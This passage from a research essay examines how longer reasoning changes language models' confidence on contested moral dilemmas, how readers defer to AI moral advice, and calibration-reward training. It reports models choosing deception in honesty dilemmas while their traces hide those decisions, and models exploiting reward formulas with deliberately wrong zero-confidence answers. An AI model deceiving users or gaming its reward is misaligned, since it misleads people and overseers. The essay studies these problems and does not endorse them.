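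The user may know how the company treats such cases and could have resolved the factual doubt immediately. They can't look up the answer to the moral one, but they could have asked themselves whether they agree with the model about mercy and rules. Instead, they get a verdict that depends on a value judgment they never saw. They also don't learn that the decision was close, which might have persuaded them to talk to someone else first.

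Making the trace available helps only partly. Few people will read several thousand words of reasoning to find one important reservation, and a provider's summary may leave it out. The trace also may not reliably show why the model gave its answer. Most users will benefit from a doubt only if it appears in the answer itself.

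## Why might longer reasoning raise confidence?

Longer reasoning could make a model more confident because each answer depends on a single reasoning trace, because training rewarded definite answers, or because the model argues for its first leaning and then treats that argument as evidence. Other effects of reasoning, such as considering alternatives, should make it less confident. Most of the evidence about these causes comes from mathematics, images and debates, so how much each one matters for contested moral questions is still largely a guess.

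### One answer from one trace

A reasoning model could write many different traces about the footbridge case, but a user sees the verdict from only one of them. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ a trace and $y$ a verdict. The overall probability of a verdict is an average over traces, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z).$$

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) divides a response this way and argues that the relevant uncertainty is about the answer across all traces, because a single response shows only one trace.

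Uncertainty after a trace can't, on average, exceed this overall uncertainty. In terms of entropy and mutual information,

$$H(Y \mid x) = H(Y \mid Z, x) + I(Y; Z \mid x).$$

Mutual information is never negative, so conditioning on a reasoning trace $Z$ cannot, on average, increase the model's uncertainty about its answer $Y$ to a question $x$, which means $H(Y \mid Z, x) \leq H(Y \mid x)$. A particular trace can still leave the model less certain, for example if it contains a strong objection near the end.

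Suppose 60 of 100 traces about the footbridge end in "permissible" and 40 in "impermissible", and the model states 95% confidence every time. Across traces, the verdict has an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1. Given any one trace, the entropy is zero, because the trace determines the verdict. Two runs agree $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. A user whose run ended in "impermissible" would see 95% confidence in a verdict that the model reaches in 40% of its runs. Comparing the 95% with the 60% share of the most common verdict, as before, gives an overconfidence gap of at least 35 points.

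A correct calculation in a trace justifies more confidence. Confidence becomes a problem when different traces lead to different answers and the model is equally sure of each. The inequality also doesn't imply that turning reasoning on makes a model more certain, because doing so can widen the overall spread of verdicts.

*The Cost of Reasoning* calls this effect implicit answer conditioning and treats it as the main reason token probabilities became a worse guide to whether its vision models were right. In one example, a model answered "3 inches" instead of 2, both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the probability of the wrong answer rose sharply as the trace converged on it, and ended up higher than without reasoning. Averaging token probabilities over ten responses doesn't solve the problem, because the model can give a different answer in each response and still assign each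 one a high probability.

The researchers also masked parts of the traces and describe the results as consistent with their explanation. The explanation would be wrong if hiding every hint of the conclusion left the model's confidence unchanged. Their results for stated confidence were mixed, so the effect may be weaker when a model reports its confidence in words or numbers.

If the argument is right, confidence depends on how firmly the trace points to an answer. The trace's length doesn't seem to matter. Longer traces went with lower confidence on average, though this may only be because harder questions produce longer traces.

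*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes a similar pattern in mathematics and logic. Uncertainty about the next token fell as traces went on, and it fell in much the same way for right and wrong answers. It did differ between them in places, enough that the full pattern of uncertainty over a trace predicted whether the answer was right. A fall in uncertainty is therefore weak evidence of a correct answer, but where in the trace it happens may be more informative.

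The closest evidence on moral questions comes from the kidney experiment by Dickerson and colleagues, in which DeepSeek-R1 favoured different patients in separate runs but never chose to flip a coin. A direct test would compare a model's stated confidence on a contested case with how often it reaches its most common verdict across repeated runs.

### Training on questions with one right answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't reward a model for well-judged doubt. Suppose that on some type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and the model can't distinguish the two cases. If it always answers A, its average reward is 0.60. If it answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, its average reward is 0.52. If it answers "I don't know", its reward is 0. Training therefore pushes the model towards always giving the likelier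 answer, and expressing doubt alongside that answer doesn't increase the reward.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compared two small Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), using 256 responses to each question and grouping them by final answer. The entropy of the answers, a measure of their spread, fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the original model almost never got right. On these harder questions, the trained model often settled on a wrong answer.

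Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, provide better evidence that overconfidence is connected to the loss of entropy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with RLVR. Afterwards, it assigned higher probabilities to both its right and wrong responses, with a smaller difference between the two. They then added a term to the training objective that penalized or rewarded entropy. Overconfidence was worst when they penalized entropy, milder with ordinary training, and milder still the more they rewarded entropy. Accuracy on a set of competition problems kept improving even when they held entropy near its original level.

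Losing entropy isn't necessarily bad, though. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that a fall can mean a model has stopped making certain errors, repeats itself less, or has lost some correct ways to solve a problem. In mathematics, researchers can tell these apart by checking which solutions work. They can't do this for the footbridge case, because they would have to know whether "permissible" is an error that training should remove or a reasonable view that it should keep.

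It is unclear how much of this transfers to moral questions. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, training on mathematics also reduced entropy on prompts outside mathematics, but by less. Their tests outside mathematics covered coding and following instructions. When Kirichenko and colleagues compared Tülu models just before and after RLVR, abstention had fallen by only one or two points.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, applied RLVR to moral reasoning. They used the expert criteria from *MoReBench* as the reward, with a small model judging which criteria each response met. DAPO, a method that simply maximizes the reward, performed best. It raised one model's average score from 0.37 to 0.67, compared with 0.61 for a method that tries to preserve a variety of good responses. The researchers had expected variety-preserving methods to do better,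 because moral dilemmas allow several defensible answers. But when they mapped high-scoring responses by meaning, the moral ones were more tightly clustered than the mathematical ones.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training for moral reasoning doesn't inherently need to preserve diversity. But reward-maximizing methods optimize the average score, so a higher average doesn't show that nothing of value was lost. The clustering might also come from the criteria, which reward every response to a dilemma for covering the same considerations. Two responses could cover all of them and still reach opposite verdicts. We'd need to compare how the verdicts split before and after this training to know whether it narrows moral opinion.

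Even if reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes models overconfident about morality, that would mainly explain why reasoning models differ from ordinary ones, and wouldn't by itself explain why the same model becomes more confident when given a larger reasoning budget.

### Building a case for the first leaning

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that in most traces about everyday conflicts, the model took a side within the first third of its analysis. If it spends the rest of the trace defending that side, its confidence could rise without any new information.

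Suppose a model starts out 60% confident that pushing the man is wrong, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. It writes five arguments for this view and treats each as independent evidence that is 1.5 times as likely if pushing is wrong as if it is permissible. The odds rise to $1.5 \times 1.5^5 \approx 11.4$, a confidence of 92%. But if the model would have produced five equally good arguments for whichever side it leaned towards, producing them is not evidence for either side, and it should still be 60% confident.

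The best evidence that something like this happens comes from debates. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each one the model privately estimated its chance of winning. The motions have no answer key, but only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates should add up to 100%.

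| Debate | Average confidence after opening | Average confidence after closing | Debates where both sides ended above 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Between two copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Between two copies, told that their chance is 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

The debates between copies of the same model are especially informative because neither side is the better debater. One side of a motion might still be easier to defend (models acting as judges gave the opposition about 70% of the wins), but that would raise one side's chance of winning only by lowering the other's.

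Some of the rise may come from when the models reported their confidence. Each model did so after writing its latest speech but before seeing its opponent's, so it had always just read a new argument for its own side. However, a well-calibrated debater would expect both sides to write new arguments, and wouldn't become more confident on average just by writing its own.

Prasad and Nguyen's experiment can't separate the effect of arguing for a side from a general tendency for confidence to rise over a long exchange. To separate them, another copy of the model could read the same debate without taking part. If its confidence in one side rose just as much, arguing for that side wouldn't be the cause. The models also had to defend an assigned side and predict whether they would win, which isn't the same as judging whether a view is true.

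Prasad and Nguyen found no relationship between overconfidence and whether a model was a reasoning model. If arguing for a position makes a model more confident in it, this may therefore happen whenever the model writes a long defense of a position, with or without reasoning training.

People show some similar tendencies. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study by Meer and Van Wesep in which American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did. They also cite Griffin and Tversky's finding that people give too much weight to how strongly evidence favours their belief and too little to how credible it is. Mei and colleagues note that people sometimes become more confident without good reason after analysing their own reasoning. These parallels make self-persuasion in models more plausible, but a model could show the same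 pattern for different reasons.

### Why reasoning might lower confidence

Longer reasoning can also make a model less confident, because the model may notice considerations it would otherwise have missed. When Yoon and colleagues removed the alternatives and backtracking from reasoning traces about factual questions, the model's calibration got worse. Someone reasoning about the footbridge case might start with the five lives, then notice that pushing the man uses him as a means, and end up less sure.

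Prasad and Nguyen tested a prompt that told debaters to think through both why they would win and why their opponent could. Confidence rose by only about 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, compared with 10 or 11 points in most of the other debates. Telling models that they faced a highly skilled opponent limited the rise less, to 6.7 points. At least in debates, a model's confidence therefore seems to depend more on what it reasons about than on how long it reasons.

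Looking for flaws in a reasoning trace doesn't always improve calibration. Mei and colleagues had a model answer a question, then gave the trace to a model whose only task was to state its confidence in the answer. In two of their three prompts, they told it to find flaws in the trace. This second step improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These effects can occur in the same trace as the ones that raise confidence. This may partly explain why the results of experiments on longer reasoning vary across models and questions.

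### Does the content of the trace matter?

All of this assumes that the arguments in a reasoning trace influence the decision. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with dilemmas that penalize honesty. In one, your manager praises you for an analysis that a teammate produced. You can correct the mistake and lose a raise of $1,000 to $100,000, depending on the version, or accept the praise and say nothing.

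One study measured the probability a model gave each option, either immediately or after 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning. The main experiments used six open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families. Without reasoning, the models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time. Reasoning made them more likely to choose it, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash more honest, but changing its reasoning setting made almost no difference.

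The researchers then checked whether the traces explained the decisions. They took traces from Gemma 27B, half of which ended in honesty and half in deception, and cut each one off before the decision became clear. Gemini 3 Flash read the remaining text, about 1,000 words on average, and predicted the decision. It was right for about 97% of the traces that ended in honesty but only about 53% of those that ended in deception.

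Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that traces are unreliable indicators of the decision seems too strong. They call the second figure no better than chance, but out of 100 traces of each kind, Gemini would have predicted deception for about 53 of the deceptive ones and only 3 of the honest ones. It would have been right about 95% of the time when it predicted deception and 75% of the time overall, compared with 50% for guessing. The traces contained a lot of information about the decision, but a reader would still have missed many of the deceptive decisions.

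Yuan and colleagues propose that the remaining effect comes from differences in how stable the answers are. Deceptive answers flipped much more often than honest ones when the researchers reworded the dilemma, sampled another response or added random noise to the model's internal activations. On this account, writing a long trace repeatedly disturbs the model, which tends to settle on the more stable answer. Part of the effect appeared when a model was asked to reason, before it had written any of the trace.

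Many traces read like balanced lists of pros and cons, yet the model gave its recommendation a probability above 90% in every case. A model can therefore be very sure of a decision without first listing arguments mostly for one side, which is evidence against self-persuasion as a complete explanation. If reasoning mostly moves a model towards its most stable answer, longer traces could also make its verdicts on contested questions more uniform, even if the arguments in them were evenly balanced. Researchers could test this by rewording questions to find the model's most stable verdict on each, then checking whether longer reasoning makes that verdict more common.

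We should also be careful about drawing parallels with humans. Yuan and colleagues cite research in which people tended to be less honest when they had time to deliberate, whereas the models in their study tended to be more honest.

### A theory of when extra reasoning stops helping

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) offers a more general theory based on active inference, in which agents choose what to observe and do by minimizing a quantity called expected free energy. In Bogdan's version, an agent is uncertain both about the world and about how reliable its evidence is. With each new piece of evidence, the agent learns something about the world but also commits more firmly to a view of its own reliability, and Bogdan treats that commitment as a penalty.

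Bogdan proves, for a particular mathematical model, that if the agent is uncertain enough about its reliability, the downside eventually outweighs what it learns, and the best policy is to stop after a few good pieces of evidence. Under a further condition, this policy is the same as "take the best", a rule of thumb, studied by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, that ignores most of the available information.

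The result depends on treating commitment as a penalty. In standard Bayesian theory, an agent doesn't expect to do worse by considering more evidence. The proof also doesn't show that language models minimize expected free energy, or that a step in a reasoning trace acts as new evidence, since a step may only restate what the model already had.

Bogdan tested a prediction of the theory and registered the analysis before collecting the data. Seven models answered 31 questions that he considered impossible to settle and 14 that had definite answers, such as simple multiplications. The unsettled questions included "cannot be determined" as an option, which counted as correct. Each model answered every question five times under each of five instructions, giving 7,875 responses.

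| Instruction | "Cannot be determined" on unsettled questions |
| --- | --- |
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| Up to three steps | 66.5% |
| About seven steps | 64.7% |
| About fifteen steps | 64.4% |
| Steps without a limit | 62.1% |

Accuracy on the questions with definite answers changed by less than two points between direct answers and answers with reasoning. The fall on the unsettled questions passed Bogdan's registered test, but most of it came from asking for any reasoning. Going from three steps to fifteen lowered the figure by only about two more points, so the experiment is much better evidence about the effect of asking for reasoning than about the effect of making it longer.

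The effect also varied between models. It was clear in all three Qwen2.5 models. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed in the same direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. The smallest model, phi3.5, did better when it reasoned. One registered robustness check allowed the effect of reasoning to differ from question to question. In that check, the probability that the effect was real fell to 93.5%, just below the 95% that the main test required.

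"Cannot be determined" may not always have been the best answer. Twenty of the 31 questions were forecasts. One of Bogdan's illustrative examples is whether trade within Africa will exceed 30% of all African trade by 2030. A model could reasonably answer "no" with 80% confidence. Because the study didn't collect confidence ratings, we can't tell a sensible forecast from an overconfident one.

Bogdan introduces the theory with a contested moral question about which of two patients, a young single parent or an older physician, should get the only ventilator. But he left open-ended dilemmas out of the test because scoring them required a panel of experts. None of the seven models he tested was trained to reason at length. The results also don't favour his theory over simpler explanations. If a reasoning trace commits a model to the answer it has been building towards, "cannot be determined"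 should become less common once the model starts to reason, whether or not reasoning minimizes free energy.

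## Do readers defer to confident moral answers?

People often move towards a model's moral verdict. In the two experiments that tested the role of reasons most directly, adding an argument did not clearly make the verdict more or less persuasive. People therefore seem to respond mainly to the verdict itself, and a long justification may add little. The evidence that longer explanations increase trust comes from factual questions.

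### How people rate moral advice from models

People tend to rate a model's moral answers at least as highly as a human's when they don't know who wrote them. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed pairs of answers about whether and why various acts were wrong to a representative sample of US adults. According to The Psychologist, participants tended to rate GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational than the human ones. But a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, points out that the human answers came from university undergraduates, and it attributes the ratings to stylistic language.

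Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared a model's advice with that of a moral expert who wrote The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. People rated the model's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct, according to *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026). Some of the columns may have been in the model's training data.

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 a sample of the columnist's writing so that the two sets of advice would be similar in style. Readers rated GPT-4's advice 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale of usefulness, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they had to choose between the two, they picked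 GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. Laypeople showed the strongest preference for it (60%). The figures for the 11 academics and clergy who took part in this comparison (56%) and for MBA students (51%) were too close to 50% to show a preference.

Meincke and colleagues then asked 642 other people about the same dilemmas. In the first group, 73% said before seeing any advice that they would rather hear from a human expert than from an AI. A second group read both pieces of advice with the sources labelled, and 53% preferred the human's. In a third group, which read the advice without labels, 46% did. The first group chose an adviser, while the other two chose the more useful text, so the fall from 73% to 53% may partly reflect the different question.

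These people were rating advice for someone else. Whether it would have changed their own judgment is a separate matter.

### Does the advice change people's judgments?

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested this with the footbridge case. Participants read a short piece of advice for or against pushing the man, then gave their own judgment. Half of the advice gave a recommendation with several sentences of argument, and the other half gave the same recommendation without the argument. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor".

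| Advice | Thought pushing was right, with argument | Thought pushing was right, without argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT says push | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT says don't push | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor says push | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor says don't push | 18% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of at least 43 percentage points, while adding the argument had no statistically detectable effect in any row. The argument did seem to make the advice more plausible, since people who followed ChatGPT's advice rated its plausibility at 4.31 out of 6 with the argument and 3.49 without it. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice that gets them out of it and justify following it afterwards.

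The 43 points probably overstate the effect on a typical reader. As planned, the researchers counted only the 1,269 people who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was, and people who barely read the advice are less likely to follow it. In an earlier experiment, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, only 41% of participants passed the same kind of check. The later study also had no group without advice, so its results can be used to compare the two kinds of advice with each other but not with no advice.

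ChatGPT wrote the advice on both sides, arguing for and against the sacrifice when the question's wording changed slightly. Krügel and colleagues report that ChatGPT later stopped taking sides on this dilemma, but Himmelreich's results show that reasoning models can still give different verdicts on it when the question is rerun or reworded. If readers move towards whichever verdict they get, variation in a model's answers can create disagreement among users who have each seen only one verdict.

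Few people will ever have to decide whether to push someone off a bridge. Landes and colleagues used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to your uncle for $200, as you promised, after finding out that you could get $300 for it online. Participants gave a judgment on a 100-point scale, chatted with a model, read its advice and judged again. In the study that varied the reasons, the advice always favoured the selfish option, in one of three forms:

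- **Good reasons:** for example, that the extra money could pay for something useful.
- **No reasons:** a recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, to match the length of the other advice.
- **Absurd reasons:** for example, that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200.

Advice without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Advice with good reasons may have moved them slightly more, by about 10 points judging from the two groups' combined average of 8.4, but the difference was not significant. Advice with absurd reasons moved people about 7 points away from the selfish option, although the researchers hadn't predicted this and treat it cautiously.

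Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice if it "seems good enough", meaning that they check it for obvious nonsense and otherwise go along with it to some extent. The model's track record mattered surprisingly little. In another of their studies, some participants first received useless advice from the model, such as holding daily interpretive dance sessions to fix a group project. These participants trusted the model less, but its next piece of sensible advice persuaded them about as much as it persuaded the other participants.

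This is particularly a problem for contested questions, because an unqualified answer to one rarely looks like nonsense. A reader checking for red flags would notice the sentient laptop, but not a competent argument that leaves out the other side.

### How large and lasting are the effects?

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran two preregistered experiments with much longer conversations. They set up one version of GPT-4o to argue from deontological principles and another from utilitarian ones. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of them and gave their own judgment after each.

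The researchers measured moral leanings with a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act produces the better overall outcome, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten, the harm isn't worth it, so both theories reject it. Let $R_{\text{con}}$ be the share of the conflicting dilemmas in which a person rejects the harm, and $R_{\text{agr}}$ the share where the theories agree. The standard estimates of the utilitarian and deontological inclinations are

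$$U = R_{\text{agr}} - R_{\text{con}}, \qquad D = \frac{R_{\text{con}}}{1 - U}.$$

Someone who rejects the harm in nine of the ten agreeing cases and five of the ten conflicting ones has $U = 0.4$ and $D = 0.5/0.6 = 0.83$. $U$ and $D$ can change separately, which is an advantage over counting verdicts because a person can come to care more about outcomes without caring less about rules.

In the first experiment, with 124 people, each model strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, which are large effects. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk by about 40% and a quarter, to 0.53 and 0.73, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. The follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may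 have remembered their earlier answers instead of applying a changed outlook.

The second experiment tested whether the discussions affected political views. The 274 American participants, including a control group that hadn't talked to a model, rated 11 proposed policies on subjects such as abortion, compulsory vaccination and gun restrictions. None of the conversations had been about these policies. The deontological model strengthened people's deontological inclination, which predicted less support for ten of the policies and a lower intention to vote for each of the 11. The utilitarian model strengthened utilitarian inclination but had no such effect on policy views.

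The reported figures are weaker evidence of transfer than a direct comparison of support for each policy would be, because they are indirect effects. They combine the model's effect on people's inclinations with the link between those inclinations and their policy views. The researchers randomly assigned the models but not the inclinations, so something else might explain the link between inclinations and policy views. The deontological model also reduced utilitarian inclination in this experiment, which could have affected policy views.

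*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found lasting shifts after much shorter conversations, but with only 53 participants. People rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, and a chatbot then tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. The high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. The low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that talked about non-moral matters.

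The design makes these shifts hard to interpret, because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate something again, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. The control ratings stayed steady, but they averaged about 5.5, where upward and downward drift would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses rule out drift as the explanation.

In both studies, the researchers instructed the models to argue for one side. The results therefore show what persistent one-sided advocacy can do, but not how much an ordinary answer changes people's minds or whether extended reasoning makes such an answer more persuasive.

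### Length, tone and visible reasoning

Readers could still give reasoning models more authority because of how their answers look. Several experiments have varied how answers look, but only some used moral questions.

| Study | Type of question | What varied | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krügel and colleagues | Moral | Argument or no argument | No detectable difference in judgments |
| Landes and colleagues | Moral | Good reasons or filler of equal length | No significant difference in persuasion |
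| Park and colleagues | Moral, with images | Tone of the reasoning | Confident tone: fewer reported errors, same agreement and trust |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Factual | Length and stated confidence | Longer or surer explanations: more confidence in the answer |
| Chen, Gao and Liang | Hiring, with a right answer | Visible or hidden reasoning | Visible reasoning: more agreement with the model |

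*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence on how the length of an explanation affects readers' confidence. Participants read a model's answer to a science, humanities or trivia question and estimated the probability that it was right. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Participants were more confident when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest responses, which gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

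Explanations that began with "I am not sure" made people much less confident in the answer than those that began with "I am sure".

Even the long explanations were much shorter than a typical reasoning trace, and most participants couldn't check the answers themselves. People usually have their own opinions about moral questions, so length might impress them less. The moral experiments that added or removed reasons are consistent with this, but they didn't compare a long moral argument with a short one. Landes and colleagues held length constant, and Krügel and colleagues deleted only a few sentences.

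Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how the tone of a model's moral reasoning affects readers. They gave each of 800 people a picture, a short scenario, a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning contained a deliberate error. The researchers reworded the reasoning to sound hedged, neutral or confident, using words such as "possibly", "likely" or "definitely".

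A confident tone made readers less critical but hardly changed their agreement with the verdict or their trust in the model. Compared with a neutral tone, it reduced the odds that a reader reported an error by about 39%. If half of readers would report an error with the neutral tone, 38% would do so with the confident one. Some of the drop may reflect fewer false reports, because the analysis appears to include reasoning without errors, where 16% of readers reported one anyway.

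The type of error made a bigger difference. Readers noticed 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omissions, where the reasoning skipped an important premise or step. They agreed with the verdict almost as much after an omission as when the reasoning was sound. An argument that leaves out the opposing view has a similar gap, although Park and colleagues didn't test that omission.

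Showing people the model's reasoning trace can also increase deference. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people predicted whether job candidates would be hired. In half of the rounds, they saw each candidate's rating for personality fit, which they knew the model didn't have. They agreed with the model in 77.3% of these rounds when its reasoning was hidden, 81.3% when they saw a brief version and 81.7% when they saw an extensive one. Knowing the rating improved their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when the reasoning was hidden, but by only 15.0 when they saw the extensive version.

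Whether people saw any reasoning mattered more than how much they saw. The extensive version was a tidied trace in which three lines of thought all reached the same recommendation, so it showed less doubt than a raw trace might. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study with easy factual questions, some participants became more doubtful after seeing a model repeatedly hesitate and check itself. Most of the others said understanding the reasoning made them trust the answer more.

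If the hiring result carries over to personal dilemmas, visible reasoning could make people neglect what only they know. For example, someone deciding whether to report a colleague may know how that colleague has treated other people, but a model can't take this into account unless they mention it.

### The case against more hedging

Making models hedge more on moral questions could also do harm. A person who has to decide by Monday whether to report a colleague gets little help from "it depends on your values". Landes and colleagues point out that moral advice must have some place in our lives, or we would have no reason to ask friends about difficult situations or read books about ethics.

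Hedging can also weaken claims that deserve confidence. Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording of a model's answers independently of whether the answers were right, and hedged wording still lowered people's confidence. A model that hedged on every moral question would likewise make people less sure that a driver shouldn't run over a pedestrian, as well as less sure about the footbridge dilemma. And where one view has far more support than another, giving both equal space misrepresents the debate.

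Developers try to address both risks in the documents that set out how their models should behave. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models to describe the significant views on a disputed topic fairly and to make clear how much support each has. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions and generally not to volunteer its own opinions on them. It also warns against false balance and deliberate vagueness. Models may not behave as these documents describe. In Madur's experiment, both companies' models gave flat verdicts on the footbridge case, though the prompt allowed little else.

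One response to the objection is that a model should help people think instead of giving them a verdict. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes this view, which holds that a moral advisor should challenge users' assumptions and encourage independent reasoning. This approach avoids deference and suits people who want to think a question through. But it doesn't help someone with a deadline, who may already have thought about the question for weeks and wants to know what another person would do.

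In most cases, a model would do better to give a clear view together with the best reason against it. In the footbridge case, it could advise against pushing and add that a sizeable minority of philosophers would push, because four more people would live. This answer avoids evasion by taking a side, and avoids false balance by making clear that fewer philosophers hold the other view. It is also consistent, since a person can hold a firm view and still regard the disagreement as reasonable. In the pedestrian case, the model could say only that the driver has to stop.

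Users who see the opposing reason also know what to check, such as whether this was the colleague's first offence. Evidence from Park and colleagues suggests that many people wouldn't notice if the answer left that reason out.

A system can't show its users disagreement that its developers removed. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives the example of MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from an ethicist's verdicts on training cases. The program needed one definitive answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Language models don't have this limitation, because their training data contains both sides of most moral debates.

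If people mostly respond to the recommendation, as Krügel and colleagues and Landes and colleagues found, they may follow a verdict just as often when it comes with the main opposing argument, though neither study tested this. Even so, they would know that the question is contested and what that argument is, which they wouldn't learn from the verdict alone.

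## What can keep warranted doubt in an answer?

Developers can try to preserve warranted doubt by changing what they reward in training or by intervening when the model answers a question. Prompts are the easiest remedy to apply. Narration-of-thought made models state more doubts, and a system prompt made them abstain more often, but a model may state a doubt only because it was told to. The other remedies are harder to apply, and most of the evidence for them comes from questions with right answers.

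### Rewarding accurate confidence

Suppose a model's answer is right 60% of the time. With ordinary RLVR, its average reward is 0.60 whether it states 60% confidence or 95%. To fix this, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

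$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

They call this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The expected squared error at a stated 60% is

$$0.6(1 - 0.6)^2 + 0.4(0.6)^2 = 0.24,$$

and at a stated 95% it is

$$0.6(1 - 0.95)^2 + 0.4(0.95)^2 \approx 0.36.$$

The average reward is therefore 0.36 for the accurate confidence and about 0.24 for the inflated one.

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$, the expected penalty is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$, which is smallest when $q = p$. The average reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer that is right 40% of the time would earn at most 0.16 on average.

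Small changes to the formula can make it favor deliberately wrong answers. If the reward contained only the penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty creates the same problem even with the correctness term. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time would receive an average penalty of about 0.67 and an average total reward of −0.07, while the deliberately wrong answer would score 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models do exploit some combined rewards in practice.

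*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula as RLCR by averaging over users with different tolerances for error. Some users want an answer only if it is almost certainly right, while others will accept a guess. An accurate confidence estimate lets each user decide whether to accept the answer.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some relevant paragraphs from many of the questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

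| Training and prompt | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | ECE, other sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary RLVR, prompted to analyse its uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLCR, without the analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR, with the analysis | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Rewarding the model for accurate stated confidence helped far more than instructing it to think about uncertainty, which suggests that reasoning about doubt isn't enough without such a reward. The uncertainty analysis also more than doubled the length of the RLCR model's responses. Calibration error on the other datasets was still 0.21, and none of them contained moral dilemmas, so these results give little reason to expect accurate confidence on moral questions.

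The method also depends on which confidence values the model already tends to state. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* points out that training uses only the values the model produces. If every sampled response to a question states 95%, there is no lower figure to reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the confidence a model states during its reasoning to the confidence it states with its answer.

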